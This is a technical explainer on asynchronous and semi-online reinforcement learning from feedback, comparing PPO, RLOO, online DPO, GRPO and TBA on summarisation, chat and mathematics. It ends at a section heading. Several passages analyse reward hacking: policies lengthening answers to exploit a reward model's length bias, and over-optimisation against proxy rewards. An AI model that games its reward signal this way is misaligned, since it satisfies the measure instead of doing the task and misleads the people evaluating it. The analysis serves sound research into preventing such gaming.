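A strict online loop alternates between generating responses and training on them, and the two jobs suit different software. Generation produces one token at a time, whereas a training update processes whole responses at once. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the specialised generation library vLLM generated text 12 times faster than the most popular training library. Engineers can run each job on its own GPUs with its own software, but then one group of GPUs sits idle while the other works.

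In asynchronous training, one group of GPUs generates the next batch while the other trains on the previous one. This keeps both groups busy, but each update uses responses generated by the policy from one update earlier. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how this delay affects learning.

### The set-up

The task was summarising Reddit posts. A larger gold model with 6.7 billion parameters replaced human judges, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment. In the main comparison, the policy and the proxy reward model were both open Pythia models with 410 million parameters. Each run made 256 updates on mini-batches of 512, for a total of about 131,000 samples.

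Noukhovitch and colleagues scored a policy by how often the gold model preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The supervised 410-million-parameter model started at 25.4%. They measured drift by the supervised model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which rises as the summaries become less likely under that model. Perplexity is only a rough substitute for KL divergence because it ignores how varied the policy's output is. A policy that always wrote the supervised model's most likely summary would have low perplexity, so it would appear to have drifted very little even though its output no longer varied.

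The team controlled how stale the responses were by generating $N$ mini-batches from the policy at once and then making $N$ updates on them. Meta's researchers later called this schedule semi-online. At $N=1$, every response comes from the current policy. At $N=64$, the last update of each round uses responses that are 63 updates old, and the whole run has only four rounds of generation.

### Staleness slowed PPO without moving its curve

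PPO did about equally well at $N=1$ and $N=2$, and its final win rate fell as $N$ rose towards 64. But all the runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against drift, and the stale runs had not moved as far along it.

With staler responses, the policy improved less but also drifted less, which suggests that staleness weakened the updates more than it misdirected them. Misdirected updates would have made the policy drift without improving, and the curve would have dropped. PPO's clip is a likely cause of the weaker updates, because it stops a favourable token from contributing once the token has become 20% more likely. Earlier updates in the same round also change the probabilities of tokens in later mini-batches, so many of those tokens have little or no effect by the time PPO reaches them.

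The stale PPO runs may therefore have ended too early rather than plateaued, and with more updates they might have continued up the same curve. The extra updates would still take up some or all of the time saved by generating less often.

### Online DPO kept most of its performance

The third method in the comparison, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), is a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. Like GRPO it has no value network. It samples $k$ responses to a prompt and sets each one's advantage to its reward minus the average reward of the others. With two responses, the update is

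$$\tfrac12\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)\,(r_1-r_2)$$

Like online DPO, this raises the probability of the higher-scored response and lowers that of the other, but the two methods differ in how much weight they give each pair.

With fresh data, the three methods finished close together. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which reused these results as baselines, reports that PPO won 86% of comparisons, online DPO 85% and RLOO 82%. Drift was almost identical, with a perplexity of 1.14 for PPO and 1.13 for the other two. PPO's one-point lead over online DPO is too small to mean much, especially since the training settings came from an earlier study of PPO on this task.

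PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as the data became more stale with increasing $N$, while online DPO stayed close to its best. At $N=4$, online DPO reached a higher win rate than the other two with less drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that only online DPO learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$, though their plot comparing the three losses stops at $N=16$.

The losses treat an old response differently. PPO and RLOO estimate how the expected reward would change under the current policy, so they have to reweight a response from an older policy by how much more or less likely it has become. For a whole response, that ratio is a product over tokens and changes fast. If each token in a 50-token summary becomes 0.4% likelier, the ratio reaches 1.22, which is beyond a clip at 1.2. Clipping the ratios loses some of the signal. Without clipping, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found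 in *Stable Asynchrony*, stale responses give REINFORCE and GRPO heavy-tailed ratios, so a small fraction of the samples dominates each update and the gradient becomes noisy.

Noukhovitch and colleagues had added PPO's ratio and clip to the RLOO used in this comparison, because without them its win rate fell to zero at $N=16$.

Online DPO needs no such ratio, because if summary A is better than summary B, that remains true whichever policy wrote them. Its gradient weight also shrinks on pairs the policy has already learned, but at the study's $\beta$ of 0.1 it shrinks so slowly that the absence of a ratio probably matters more.

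Stale data can still harm training with a pairwise loss, as Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment showed. But full shuffling could move a pair thousands of updates from its original place. A delay of a few dozen updates is much closer to their partial shuffling, which did little harm.

### What the two-sample control settles

Online DPO trained on two responses to each prompt and PPO on only one, so online DPO's robustness to stale data might have come from the extra response. To check this, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran a best-of-two baseline, which samples two responses and fine-tunes the policy on the one with the higher reward. The baseline's performance also fell as the data grew stale, so having two responses to choose from isn't enough to make a method robust. They suggest that online DPO's robustness may come from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

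The failure of the best-of-two control is weak evidence about how PPO would do with two responses per prompt. Best-of-two discards the worse response, has no term for the reference policy, and ran at a third of the learning rate because it overfitted quickly. Running PPO with two responses per prompt would be a more direct test.

RLOO is arguably the better control, and it counts against the contrast explanation. According to the study's main text, RLOO used one response per prompt, but the appendix gives $k=2$, and a leave-one-out average can't be computed from a single response. If the appendix is right, RLOO trained on two responses, raised the probability of one and lowered that of the other, and still lost much of its performance. Contrast alone would then be insufficient too, and the remaining explanation would be how online DPO weights a pair, together with its lack of a ratio between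 the current and sampling policies.

### A larger policy helps, a larger reward model does not

Noukhovitch and colleagues next varied the policy and proxy sizes separately, using only online DPO. With the proxy fixed at 410 million parameters, staleness hurt larger policies less. The smallest policy ended far from its best result at $N=16$ and $N=32$, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy was still close to its best at $N=64$, possibly because it started from a win rate of 35.2% and had less to learn.

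Enlarging the proxy reward model while keeping the policy at 410 million parameters let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift, as Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation would predict, but stale runs still didn't catch up with fresh ones. At $N=64$ the smallest proxy gave the highest win rate. A better reward model reduces reward hacking but doesn't make old responses more relevant to the current policy. Whether a larger policy would also make PPO more tolerant of stale data is an open question, because these runs didn't include PPO.

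### How much time asynchrony saves

In a real asynchronous loop, with responses one update old, online DPO matched the win rate of synchronous training at all three policy sizes. At 2.8 billion parameters, the asynchronous loop trained about 25% faster than the synchronous one on four A100 GPUs.

The team then trained a general chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 human-written demonstrations, sampled three more answers to each prompt, and had GPT-4o compare all the pairs. A reward model trained on those comparisons labelled 100,000 samples during online DPO. The team also ran PPO with the same reward model. GPT-4o compared each final policy's answers with the human answers in a held-out test set.

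| Policy | Win rate | Average response length | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 31.8% | 198 | – |
| Online DPO, synchronous | 57.2% | 286 | 213 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 291 | 154 |
| PPO, synchronous | 53.0% | 220 | 507 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 229 | 446 |

The times in the table imply a saving of 28%, while the headline saving of about 40% comes from two other times in the same paper, 230 and 142 minutes. In theory the loop should run at the speed of its slower half, but passing new weights to the GPU that generates responses and sharing one Python process added several seconds to each step.

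Asynchrony hardly affected PPO either, consistent with its similar results at $N=1$ and $N=2$. PPO took more than twice as long to train as online DPO, because its value network must also be trained and takes up memory that could otherwise hold larger batches.

Online DPO scored about four points higher than PPO on quality, reversing the ranking from the summarisation task. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker result to instability and the difficulty of tuning it. There is some support for this, since drift spiked in both PPO runs and the team had to lower the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 because PPO did poorly at 0.03.

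But PPO reached a similar score on the proxy reward, so it didn't clearly fail to optimise it. Online DPO's answers were 30% longer in the synchronous runs, and language model judges tend to favour longer answers. GPT-4o had also labelled the data used to train the reward model, so it is a less independent judge than the gold model in the summarisation runs. The four-point gap may therefore reflect style as much as quality.

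### Faster training at the cost of drift

A one-update delay still leaves GPUs idle if generation and training take different amounts of time. When generation is slower, engineers can make several updates on each mini-batch instead of one. For the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter policies, the extra updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of generated responses. At every model size, however, the policy had drifted further by the time it reached a given win rate.

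Reusing a batch therefore moves the curve, although staleness alone did not move it for PPO. A stale mini-batch still contains responses that the policy hasn't trained on, while a second pass over the same pairs adds no new information about which summaries are good. Because hard-label DPO has no finite target for the gap between two responses, the extra updates can keep pushing apart particular wordings that the policy already ranks correctly. This explanation is an inference from the loss, but it fits the extra drift.

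When training is slower than generation, the spare generation time can be used to sample more responses. At 2.8 billion parameters, an update on three GPUs took twice as long as generating a batch on one. The team sampled four responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. The gap in proxy reward between the paired responses roughly doubled, close to the factor of 1.8 expected if scores were normally distributed. Learning sped up so much that they halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The policy reached the same gold win rate 2.5 times faster than in synchronous training, but again with more drift. The extra drift was smaller for larger policies but still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

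An engineer who only wants a high win rate may accept this trade. Someone relying on a weak proxy should be more reluctant.

### School mathematics, without a proxy

The same study includes a comparison with no learned reward model to fool. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Rho-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. RLOO and online DPO both sampled four solutions per problem. RLOO trained on all four, and online DPO on the best and worst.

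| Method | Test accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 40.3% | – |
| PPO, synchronous | 50.3% | 864 |
| RLOO, synchronous | 50.0% | 385 |
| Online DPO, synchronous | 52.2% | 218 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 129 |

Online DPO was 2.2 points more accurate than RLOO and took less time, but it drifted further, with a perplexity of 1.092 against 1.078. The comparison with PPO is less reliable because the PPO figures come from earlier work by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, who used different hardware and more training samples. They also developed a more elaborate PPO variant that estimates the value of a partial solution from extra samples. It reached 53.4% accuracy, better than online DPO, but needed about 68 hours.

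Asynchronous online DPO was 68% faster on the mathematics task, meaning it took 41% less time. This is close to the chatbot's 38% reduction in time.

### A later method with online DPO as its baseline

Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), which Bartoldson and colleagues introduced in March 2025, takes training on old responses much further. Its loss for a response is

$$\left(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

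This is zero for every response only when the policy is the normalised $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which is also PPO's target. The responses can come from any policy that gives every response nonzero probability, so the loss doesn't need a ratio to correct for responses generated by an older policy.

TBA estimates $\log Z(x)$ from a group of responses to the same prompt. With this estimate, the loss for a group of two is $(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r)^2/4\beta^2$, which is, up to a constant, the squared loss on reward gaps that Fisch and colleagues used offline. For larger groups, it is proportional to the average of that loss over all pairs. TBA is thus closely related to online DPO, but it keeps the size of the reward gap.

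Most of the GPUs continuously generate responses and store them, with their rewards, in a shared buffer. One GPU trains on samples from the buffer. In the summarisation runs, the generating GPUs and the training GPU exchanged data and weights every ten updates. For about half of the training prompts, the training GPU used the most recent responses, which were up to 19 updates old. For the rest, it used responses of any age, mostly ones with high rewards.

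With the 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, TBA's win rate was 86% at a perplexity of 1.13, equal to on-policy PPO and one percentage point above on-policy online DPO. On four A100 GPUs, TBA was about five times faster than asynchronous online DPO, and 3.8 times faster at 2.8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it averaged 54.6% over three runs and took 82 minutes, compared with 52.6% and 129 minutes for asynchronous online DPO.

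Not all of that speed comes from asynchrony. TBA's shorter summarisation runs used about 41,000 training samples, a third as many as the online DPO runs. TBA also trained on 20 responses per prompt and used three GPUs for generation, while online DPO used two responses and one GPU. Bartoldson and colleagues took the online DPO results from the earlier study without tuning online DPO for the new conditions. The comparison shows that TBA is an efficient system, but not how much of its advantage comes from its loss function.

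Even TBA performed worse with too little recent data. The 410-million-parameter policy won 80% of comparisons when 60% of prompts used the latest responses and 82% when 50% did, but only 67% when 40% did. A policy can learn poorly from old responses even when its loss has the right solution on data of any age. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Bartoldson and colleagues extended the experiments to models of up to 7 billion parameters and reported gains over both online DPO and Dr. GRPO, a modified form of GRPO.

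Asynchronous training has since become the dominant approach at scale, according to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries, partly because a batch of long reasoning responses can take hours to generate on a single GPU. Policy-gradient methods still need safeguards against stale data. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* lists a correction for the ratio between the current and sampling policies as necessary for convergence, and its example configuration only allows responses that are at most one step old.

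## Syncing less often: Meta's 2025 comparison of online DPO with GRPO

The asynchronous training study tested stale responses mostly on small models that summarised Reddit posts. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested them on an 8-billion-parameter chat model and compared online DPO with GRPO. DPO performed almost as well when they refreshed the generator only every 5 or 10 updates, or every 100 in mathematics, and fully online DPO finished close to GRPO.

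They also trained with a learned reward model on open-ended prompts and with an answer-checking program on math problems. A policy can't easily exploit the checker, so a failure that appears with the checker probably comes from the training method, while one that appears only with the reward model is more likely to come from the reward.

### Two tasks and one starting model

Every main run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the policy, called the generator, ran on separate GPUs and produced the training responses. The generator received the latest weights every $s$ updates, so $s=1$ is online training, $s=\infty$ is offline, and anything between is semi-online.

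For mathematics, the team took problems from the NuminaMath collection and removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. The checker gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, counting equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 1/2 as matches. For DPO, the team paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped any problem whose samples were all right or all wrong. Those problems gave GRPO no learning signal, because every advantage was zero.

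The open-ended prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and GRPO used the raw scores.

The team ran GRPO only at $s=1$. PPO corrects for old responses with a ratio for each token, and the proof behind that correction assumes each token has its own advantage. GRPO gives a whole response one advantage, so the team considered the correction unproven for GRPO and left it out. The study therefore shows that DPO tolerates stale data, but doesn't show whether it does so better than GRPO.

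### Mathematics: no visible cost from syncing less often

The team sampled 50 solutions to each test problem and averaged the accuracy.

| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
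| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO improved about half as much as online DPO. The other four methods show no trend with $s$, and the differences between them are too small to rank them. The reported errors, 1.1 to 1.3 points on MATH500 for these four, come from resampling answers from a single trained model. Two training runs with identical settings could differ by more.

The similarity between online DPO and GRPO is less surprising than Lanchantin and colleagues suggest, because in this experiment the two were nearly the same algorithm. In the online mathematics runs, the team updated DPO's reference policy together with the generator, which at $s=1$ means at every step. The policy and reference are then identical whenever the loss is computed, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a gradient weight of ½. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of solving a given problem.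 The expected DPO step on a usable pair is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]\Big)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

GRPO's update is proportional to $\nabla p$ when each advantage is the score minus the group's average. For any one problem, both methods therefore move the model in exactly the same direction, towards a higher chance of a correct answer.

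Online DPO and GRPO differ slightly in how much weight they give each problem. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $N$ samples contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. Multiplying this by $1/(p(1-p))$ gives DPO's relative weight on the problem. With eight samples, that weight is about 4 for a problem the policy solves half the time and approaches 8 for very hard or very easy ones. GRPO weights all problems equally, apart from its small KL penalty.

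The same calculation explains why two experiments brought no gain. In the first, the team paired every correct response with every incorrect one and averaged the losses. With a synced reference, this has the same expected gradient as one random pair, so it can only reduce noise, and noise apparently wasn't what limited the policy. In the second, they added a small GRPO term to this all-pairs loss, but that term supplies more of the gradient the loss already provides. Larger groups didn't help GRPO much either. Its MATH500 accuracy was 55.7% with four responses per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

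DPO has the practical advantage of needing less memory than GRPO during the update, because it computes gradients on two responses per prompt rather than the whole group. Semi-online training also lets the generator answer all the prompts for the next $s$ updates in parallel.

### Open-ended prompts: two benchmarks and two judges

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the open-ended policies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each with two judges, GPT-4-1106 (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) and GPT-4o. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes the standard versions of both benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a statistical correction for length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries, over half of them about coding, and the answers are compared with those from an older GPT-4 model.

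| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

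The paper's version of this table swaps the headings of the two middle columns. The error is clear from the uncertainty estimates, since AlpacaEval has standard errors and Arena-Hard has confidence intervals, and the paper's later table of GPT-4o results confirms the order used here. The error also affected the text, which reports online DPO's average improvement over offline DPO as 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. With the headings corrected, the improvements are about 58% and 44%.

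Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval under both judges. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored five points higher than GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but four points lower with GPT-4o. Both gaps are larger than the reported confidence intervals, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain why the ranking on Arena-Hard changes with the judge.

The measured improvement also depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval, online DPO gained 56 points under GPT-4-1106 but only 31 under GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, it gained 39 and 23 points, respectively. GPT-4o gave the starting model higher scores than GPT-4-1106 did, so its smaller gains aren't simply due to stricter scoring. Training must have given the policy some qualities that GPT-4-1106 scores much more highly than GPT-4o does. This doesn't prove reward hacking, since either judge could be right about those qualities, but a large part of the headline gain depends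 on using GPT-4-1106 as the judge.

The offline baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. The open-ended runs lasted 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so they went through the 1,000 prompts about 48 times. An online run gets new responses on every pass. An offline run that generated its responses once would have trained on the same 1,000 pairs each time, although the team did choose the offline run's best checkpoint.

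### What the reward model did to mathematics

Testing each policy on the task it wasn't trained for gives the clearest evidence about the reward model. All the trained models in this table used online DPO, and GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
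| WildChat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| WildChat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then WildChat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, untrained* | 67.2 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

Training on WildChat with the reward model cut MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. The policy already trained on mathematics lost all its gains under the same training and ended at 33.3%.

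Athene-RM-8B, on ordinary chat prompts, evidently didn't reward correct answers enough to preserve the policy's mathematical ability. The WildChat runs also used a weaker $\beta$ than the mathematics runs, 0.01 instead of 0.1, which may have let the policy drift too far. But the run that mixed both kinds of prompt also used $\beta=0.01$ and a fixed reference, and it reached 57.3%, so weak regularisation doesn't destroy mathematical ability as long as something in the training rewards correct answers. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, because the mathematics prompt asks for a specific closing sentence and a policy trained on chat may have stopped writing it.

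GRPO might have done the same damage, since it was maximising the same reward model's scores, but the team had limited computing resources and ran these experiments only with DPO.

Mathematics training after WildChat raised AlpacaEval by 9 points and Arena-Hard by 12 without a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that both benchmarks include prompts with checkable answers, which a chat reward model judges poorly. The high AlpacaEval score of the policy trained in the opposite order is harder to interpret, because its WildChat stage also differed from the WildChat-only run in using 100,000 samples and allowing responses twice as long.

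### Longer with the reward model, shorter with the checker

Responses to open-ended prompts grew longer throughout online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to exploit a length bias in the reward model. Responses can also grow longer without a separate reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that offline DPO lengthened responses in all three of its settings, in one from an average of 100 to 164. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added a length term to the DPO loss and avoided a large increase in length while keeping quality about the same, as judged by GPT-4. In an online loop, it is simpler to subtract a length penalty from the reward model's score before choosing the pair.

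On mathematics, the team sometimes had the opposite problem: responses collapsed to a very short length when the reference policy was kept fixed or training was faster. At the start of training, the model's short solutions were correct more often than its long ones, so the preferred response in a pair tended to be shorter. Stable runs later moved gradually to longer solutions, while unstable runs kept shortening their responses until little reasoning was left.

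Lanchantin and colleagues call this reward hacking as well, but the two cases are different. On open-ended prompts, longer responses earned higher scores from the reward model. On mathematics, the reward on held-out problems fell as responses collapsed, so the policy wasn't exploiting the checker. Training had pushed a pattern that helped early on far past the point where it was useful. A better reward model could reduce the length problem on open-ended prompts but not the collapse on mathematics.

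The team also found GRPO less stable when it divided each response's loss by the response's length. Dividing by length weakens the gradient from long responses, including correct ones, and could push the policy towards short answers.

### Sudden collapse and Adam's epsilon

DPO training often went well for a while and then suddenly broke down. The team found that a larger $\epsilon$ in the Adam optimiser made this less common.

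Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient. With a learning rate $\eta$, it changes the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt v$ makes the step size almost independent of the gradient's size. If a parameter's gradient shrinks from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the step shrinks by only 8% with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, but about tenfold with the team's value of $10^{-4}$.

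This matters for DPO because its gradient shrinks on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If most pairs in a batch are like that, Adam with a small $\epsilon$ scales the remaining gradient back up, and much of it may be noise. Lanchantin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a small $\epsilon$ keeps updates nearly constant even where the loss is flat.

By a rough calculation, the larger $\epsilon$ cut Adam's steps in the mathematics runs to at most about a tenth of their normal size. Those runs limited the gradient norm to 1.0. Spread evenly over 8 billion parameters, that is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$ per parameter, or a ninth of $\epsilon$. Because $\epsilon$ was so much larger than the typical gradient, Adam behaved almost like plain gradient descent with momentum. The team notes that a larger $\epsilon$ slows learning and that a higher learning rate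 or a looser gradient limit can compensate.

A larger $\epsilon$ isn't always safer. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning tends to use larger values than supervised learning, and that a larger $\epsilon$ can stabilise training by avoiding division by small numbers. But when *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) pretrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a high learning rate, lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss and raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. The gradients had shrunk to about the size of $\epsilon$, which made the updates too small. Whether $\epsilon$ is too large therefore depends on the typical gradient size, which differs from one kind of training to another.

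### Why $s=100$ worked for mathematics and failed for chat

DPO had its best MATH500 score when the generator was refreshed every 100 updates. The same schedule was too unstable to use on open-ended prompts. Almost all the DPO settings differed between the two tasks.

| Setting | Mathematics | Open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Adam $\epsilon$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Limit on gradient norm | 1.0 | 0.1 |
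| Reference policy (online and semi-online) | Synced with the generator | Fixed |
| Prompts per update | 64 | 32 |

The most important difference is probably the step size. If the mathematics runs took steps about a tenth as large, 100 of their updates moved the policy roughly as far as 10 updates in the chat runs. The largest delay that worked for chat, $s=10$, is about what we would expect from this estimate. The tighter gradient limit in the chat runs would have had little effect on step size. It limits sudden spikes, but when gradients are consistently small, Adam scales the updates back up.

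Repetition is another likely cause. In a hundred updates, the runs on open-ended prompts go through all 1,000 prompts three times before the generator changes, while the mathematics runs use 6,400 problems from a pool of more than 250,000. DPO also limits updates by reducing a pair's gradient weight as its log-ratio gap grows, but this effect was very weak in the chat runs. At $\beta=0.01$, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 only when the gap reaches 110, ten times the gap needed at $\beta=0.1$.

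The team didn't vary these settings one at a time, so the failure doesn't show that open-ended tasks need fresher data. The offline result for chat is also somewhat doubtful, because offline DPO never refreshes its generator and ran with the same settings that made $s=100$ unstable.

### What syncing the reference does to drift

Online DPO on mathematics was more likely to collapse when the reference model was kept fixed, and syncing it with the policy solved the problem. This seems backwards, because a fixed reference is supposed to keep the policy from drifting too far.

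With hard labels, though, DPO's reference only determines how much weight each pair gets. The gradient on a pair always pushes in the direction of its label, so the reference never pulls the policy back. A KL penalty like GRPO's has its own gradient, which points back towards the reference. That could explain why *Ring-Zero* (2026) found the opposite when training a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty there led to a collapse in entropy and then in reward.

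A fixed reference can also make the weights DPO gives to pairs erratic. The implicit reward sums log-ratios over every token, so after some training the gap between two long solutions can be large in either direction. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair with a gap of 30 in summed log-ratios gets a weight of 0.05 if the gap favors the chosen solution and 0.95 if it favors the rejected one. A few misranked pairs can then dominate a batch. Syncing the reference with the policy resets every gap to zero. Erratic weights are a plausible cause of the collapse, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test this.

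*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) gives a related argument for offline DPO. The curvature of the loss depends on $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the implicit reward gap. This factor is 0.25 when the gap is zero and 0.045 when it reaches 3. The paper suggests that once the loss is this flat, a policy that has begun to lower the probability of good responses has trouble reversing the decline. Updating the reference restores the curvature.

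The drawback is that the policy can drift much further, since $T$ rounds with a moving reference can end at the same policy as one run at $\beta/T$. With syncing at every update, the implicit rewards are always zero, so $\beta$ only scales the gradient and no longer restrains the policy. How far the policy drifts then depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. At $s=100$, the reference still restrains the policy somewhat within each block of 100 updates, but not across the whole run.

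More drift doesn't necessarily lower quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter policies on Anthropic's dialogues and found that updating the reference model during training gave better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The best policies trained this way were also further from the starting model than the best ones trained with a fixed reference. Some of the gain on chat benchmarks came with longer answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the reference every 32 steps raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 37.9% to 47.2%, but the length-controlled rate only from 40.3% to 42.8%.

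*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested reference resets against a gold reward model, which better measures whether the extra drift is harmful. It compared two GRPO runs on Reddit summaries, one at $\beta=0.3$ with the reference reset every 200 steps and one at $\beta=0.06$ without resets. After enough resets for the two targets to match, the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. The table gives win rates against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

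| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| Offline DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| Offline DPO with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Their explanation is that late in each interval, training settles on responses whose proxy score changes little when the policy changes slightly. A high score that disappears after a small change is often an error in the reward model, so the proxy scores these responses more accurately. Offline DPO has no reward model with such errors, which may be why resets hardly helped it.

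Online DPO also has a reward model, so by this reasoning it might benefit as GRPO did. But Ackermann and colleagues got their gains with long intervals between syncs, and longer intervals generally worked better. Syncing at every update gives the policy no time to settle. Their gains also didn't carry over well to general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, GRPO with resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% at three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty.

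A moving reference can also preserve mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that when a policy distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next reference, the distortion carries over to the next round and can grow. This risk is smaller with a checker, whose labels stay accurate, than with a frozen reward model. Consistent with this, the Meta team synced the reference for mathematics and kept it fixed for chat.

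NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference for another reason. It found that in long GRPO runs, the KL term can come to dominate the loss until the policy barely changes. Resetting the reference and the optimiser's running averages lets learning continue.

### Entropy collapse, and an added likelihood term

In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution fell sharply, meaning that the policy put nearly all its probability on one token at each step. Average response length stayed stable in these runs, so this is a separate problem from the length collapse. Entropy didn't appear to collapse in offline DPO, but the team measured it on the training responses, which don't come from the current policy in an offline run, so the measurement could have missed a collapse.

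Entropy fell with both GRPO and DPO, so the pairwise loss isn't the cause. A checker gives every correct solution the same full reward, with no bonus for variety. The policy samples its most likely correct solution most often, so training reinforces that solution most and makes it even more likely. Entropy fell less on open-ended prompts, possibly because a reward model gives graded scores, so a better response can nearly always score higher.

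The team tried adding an entropy bonus to the loss, with four strengths from 0.0001 to 0.0005, but couldn't reliably keep entropy stable. A fixed bonus is hard to get right because it has to offset a pressure on entropy that changes during training. It also rewards uncertainty at every token, including the many places in a calculation where only one continuation is right. *Scaling Up RL* relies on the KL penalty to keep entropy up, but online DPO with a reference synced at every step has no such penalty.

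Another proposed remedy was an extra term that directly raises the likelihood of the preferred response. In earlier work on DPO in rounds, this term had countered the tendency for preferred responses to become less likely during training. It made no difference here, and the team's explanation is that the probability of the preferred responses hadn't fallen much in the first place.

### Choosing a checkpoint with the reward model that trained it

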